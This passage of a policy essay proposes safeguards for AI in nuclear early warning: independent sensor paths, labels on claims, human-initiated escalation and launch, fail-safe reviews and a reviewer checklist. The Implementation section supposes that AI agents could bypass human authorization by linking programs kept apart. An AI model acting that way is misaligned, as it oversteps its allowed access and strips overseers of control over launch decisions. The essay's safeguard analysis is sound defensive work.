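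A command can protect the first stage by keeping two sensor paths that reach people without passing through the same model. If both used one model, the same error could appear in both and be mistaken for confirmation. One path might carry infrared satellite data through whatever software the command prefers. In the other, a radar operator might read the track from older, rule-based software and report it by voice.

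The command should also not count AI as one of the two phenomenologies, a position Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists has taken. Both are physical effects that sensors measure, and an AI model doesn't measure anything. It may use satellite data and intelligence reports to estimate a 97% chance of an attack before any radar has detected a missile, but the warning is still based on only one kind of measurement.

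This costs money, because the command has to maintain two sets of software and train crews on both. It may also make detection less sensitive, since a model that combines raw data from satellites and radars might pick out a faint track that neither path would report alone. The command could still display that model's result, as long as nobody treated it as confirmation.

The two programs can lose their independence during routine maintenance. A contractor might rebuild both from the same base model, or train both on the same simulated attacks, and the crews would see no difference. The rule also gives little protection against a missile from a nearby submarine, because the second sensor may detect it too late.

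An inspector from the same country with the right clearance could check this more thoroughly than a foreign government, which could count the radars but could not see what software processes their data. The inspector could ask which models and training data each path uses, then measure how often one path repeats the other's false alarms. To show that the repeat rate is below 1%, the inspector would need 300 independent false alarms with no repeats. At the rate NORAD held conferences on possible threats in 1983, collecting that many would have taken a little over a year, even if every conference had come from a false alarm in one path. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take nearly 12 years, so the inspector would have to rely partly on simulations.

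### Analysis

An officer who receives a machine's analysis needs to know that a machine produced it. Shanahan's proposal to disclose the use of generative AI is a good start, but if AI is integral to a command's analysis, nearly every report will carry a general label and officers will stop reading it. A better label would apply to a particular claim, such as the missile type or the number of launches. It would name the model and the data the model used, and flag any other report on the call that depends on the same model.

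The label has to stay with the claim when someone copies it into another document. In the case of the Chinese ship, a standard report format helped conceal that a chatbot had done the analysis. An inspector could put a labeled claim into an intelligence exercise and check whether the label is still there several reports later.

The display should also show how uncertain the analysis is and what else could explain the data. On 9 November 1979, a useful display might have listed both a mass attack and test data in the live system as possible explanations for the missiles on the screen. It would also have shown whether the satellites had detected any launches, since that evidence could settle which explanation was right.

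Alternative explanations take time to read, and a long list of unlikely ones could make officers doubt a real warning. A model may also produce implausible alternatives, which would make the explanation it ranks first look stronger than it is. An inspector can check for this using past events whose causes are now known. If the list omitted the true cause in most of the cases where the model was wrong, it gives officers little help in catching the model's errors.

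People also need access to the underlying data, but access is not enough, as shown by the Berlin students who opened the right gauges and still accepted a wrong diagnosis. One remedy is to have the officer look at the sensor data and record a brief judgement before seeing the model's answer. This takes some of the few minutes available, so a command might require it of one officer while the others work with the model. It will fail if that officer hears colleagues discussing the model's answer before recording a judgement.

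The records would show whether people were really checking. Suppose later evidence establishes that a model was wrong in 2% of 1,000 events, and officers never overruled it. Then they accepted

$$1{,}000 \times 0.02 = 20$$

wrong analyses. An inspector who saw only that officers and the model always agreed might take it as a sign of quality.

### Selection

A high rating from a machine should not be enough to convene a conference, bring in more senior people or remove an option from the president's list. Software could alert duty officers to any event, but someone who had looked at the sensor data would have to decide whether to escalate. The display would keep all the prepared options accessible, including waiting for more evidence.

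An officer who hesitates over a warning of a real attack leaves the president less time to decide, and one who has collapsed or left the room could block the warning altogether. Alerting several command posts at once would address an officer's absence but would not prevent delays caused by hesitation.

This safeguard can remain in the rules but stop working in practice. Wrongly dismissing a high rating is a far worse mistake for an officer than waking people for an unnecessary conference. Most officers will therefore convene a conference whenever the rating is high, and the machine will control escalation even though a person always takes the final step of convening it. Exercise records would reveal this. If officers convened a conference after all 200 high ratings, including 50 false ones planted by the organizers, the human step added nothing. If they held back on 40 of the false ratings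 and none of the real ones, it was working well.

Software can also narrow the options long before a crisis. Kimball worries that AI's speed could undermine human oversight of the plans behind a decision as well as the decision itself. If software helps planners choose which strikes to prepare, the president will never see the ones it filtered out. A reviewer should check a sample of these to see whether planners can explain why each was left out. This takes planners' time, but it is one of the easier safeguards because they have years to do it.

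### Implementation

The rule for the last stage is that people must authorize a launch, and nothing happens if they don't act. A machine that launches after a countdown unless someone vetoes it breaks this rule, even if a person is watching. The United States already follows the rule, because its launch software does nothing until crews act.

The main cost is greater exposure to decapitation, which a government can reduce by delegating launch authority to other officers instead of automating retaliation.

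Human authorization doesn't protect against a false warning that crews can't question, and it can fail because of a setting nobody noticed, as with the Patriot unit in automatic mode. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, could also bypass human authorization by connecting programs that engineers had kept apart. Shanahan wants both to direct such agents towards specific tasks and to prohibit certain actions, though he thinks enforcing the prohibitions will be much harder. For example, an agent that picks the best route for a launch message should have no access to the program that composes the message.

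An inspector can test this stage more directly than the others. At a site separate from the live network, the inspector gives the software all the inputs it would receive in an attack and tells the crew to do nothing. If a launch order goes out, the system has failed. The inspector should repeat the test in each of the system's modes. The test would be much less convincing to a foreign government, which would have to trust that the software at the test site matched the software in use.

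### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review examines a country's whole nuclear weapons system for weaknesses that could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorized use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* describes such reviews as periodic and comprehensive. The initiative has promoted them since 2020 with three networks of security specialists, and wants every nuclear state to carry them out. The European Leadership Network's *Global nuclear fail safe meeting summaries and related documents* says the reviews cover mistakes caused by a false warning of attack. A government can begin one without a treaty or negotiations with its rivals.

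AI changes what the reviewers have to examine. The Nuclear Threat Initiative identifies three assumptions behind earlier reviews that may no longer hold: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers can test a technology adequately. Reviewers of warning software would investigate each one. Engineers would test the model on unusual data, and reviewers would plant errors to see whether human judgement still changes the result. Reviewers would also have to count the real events behind each claimed error rate, separately from simulated ones, to find out whether testing was adequate.

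The initiative also observes that people who build advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, while many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI. A review team therefore needs people from both groups, and they would need access to secrets that governments rarely share with outsiders.

Periodic reviews can miss most versions of software that changes often. If a command reviews its systems every five years but updates a model every three months, reviewers will examine about one version in 20. It would be better to reopen the relevant part of the review whenever someone changes a model, its training data or an alarm threshold. A contractor can change a threshold in an afternoon. Perry World House thinks people overstate the problem of AI's rapid progress because militaries absorb new technology slowly, which is probably true of whole new systems but not of small changes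 like these.

Reviews, or at least their most important findings, are also secret. The public may learn that a review took place without learning whether the government fixed anything. A legislature can reduce this problem by having its own cleared staff read the full report and follow up on its recommendations.

### The case against upstream limits

Critics of limits on AI in sensing and analysis have two good points. First, better analysis could prevent a war, and Shanahan himself includes improved early warning among AI's possible stabilizing effects. Second, nobody can verify such limits from abroad, because the satellites that photograph missile silos can't detect which program interprets a radar signal. A country that kept to the limits might therefore have worse warning than a rival that broke them.

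In reply to the point about accuracy, these safeguards restrict where a command puts a model more than whether it uses one. The earlier example had 10 million occasions and two sensors that each give a false alarm on 0.1% of them. Suppose a new model cuts false alarms by 90% in any path that uses it and misses no more real attacks than the old software.

| Arrangement | False alarms in the first path | Share repeated by the second | False alarms in both |
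|---|---|---|---|
| Old software in both paths, independent errors | 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| New model in the first path only, independent errors | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 |
| New model in both paths, 1% of errors shared | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| New model in both paths, identical errors | 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 |

On these invented numbers, putting the model in one path makes false confirmation ten times rarer. Putting it in both could make false confirmation a hundred times more common, and the whole benefit disappears if the paths share just 1% of their errors. Limiting the model to one path therefore keeps most of what AI offers. However, if the two copies made completely independent mistakes, using the model in both paths would reduce false confirmations further, to about one in 100 million occasions. A command that could prove this independence would have a case for an exception.

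Verification matters less here than for a limit on missiles. A country becomes weaker if it destroys missiles while its rival secretly keeps them, but an independent radar path makes it less likely to start a war by mistake, whatever software its rival uses. It has a reason to keep the path even if it is certain that the rival is cheating, so fail-safe reviews can work without a treaty.

This reply doesn't cover every use of AI in the earlier stages. Shanahan warns that AI could learn to find an adversary's mobile launchers and submarines, which could tempt a country to strike first. A government that gave up such tracking would lose a military advantage, so it would want proof that its rival had done the same. That proof would be very hard to get. A country also shouldn't relax its own precautions because a rival has promised human control.

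Governments can still make their behaviour easier to understand. Lonergan treats the US–China dialogue and incident channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to reduce secrecy and help rivals communicate. If faulty software led the United States to disperse its bombers, an official could use the channel to explain why before China responded. China might not believe the explanation, and officials might hesitate to admit a fault in their warning system during a crisis. The explanation would be more credible if officials had already reported minor incidents before the crisis. Perry World House adds that AI's commercial origins may make agreements easier, because standards and testing methods are already partly public and governments can refer to them without revealing classified programmes.

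### A checklist for reviewers

Someone reviewing a proposed system should ask for a document or a test result in answer to each of these questions:

1. Which stage does the software serve, and who uses its output next, including people outside nuclear command?
2. If the model is wrong, which sensor data can still reach the decision-maker without passing through it or through a model trained on the same data?
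3. How many real events support the claimed error rate, and how many simulated ones?
4. How often does the second sensor path repeat the first one's false alarms?
5. Does the label showing AI's contribution survive when someone copies the result into another report?
6. Can an officer examine the data before seeing the model's answer, in the time a real warning would allow?
7. Does any rating automatically convene a conference, raise the readiness of forces or remove an option?
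8. What does the system do, in each of its modes, if nobody touches it?
9. Who can change the model, its thresholds or its level of automation, and which of those changes would require a new review?
10. In exercises with planted errors, how often did people overrule the system, and how often were they right?
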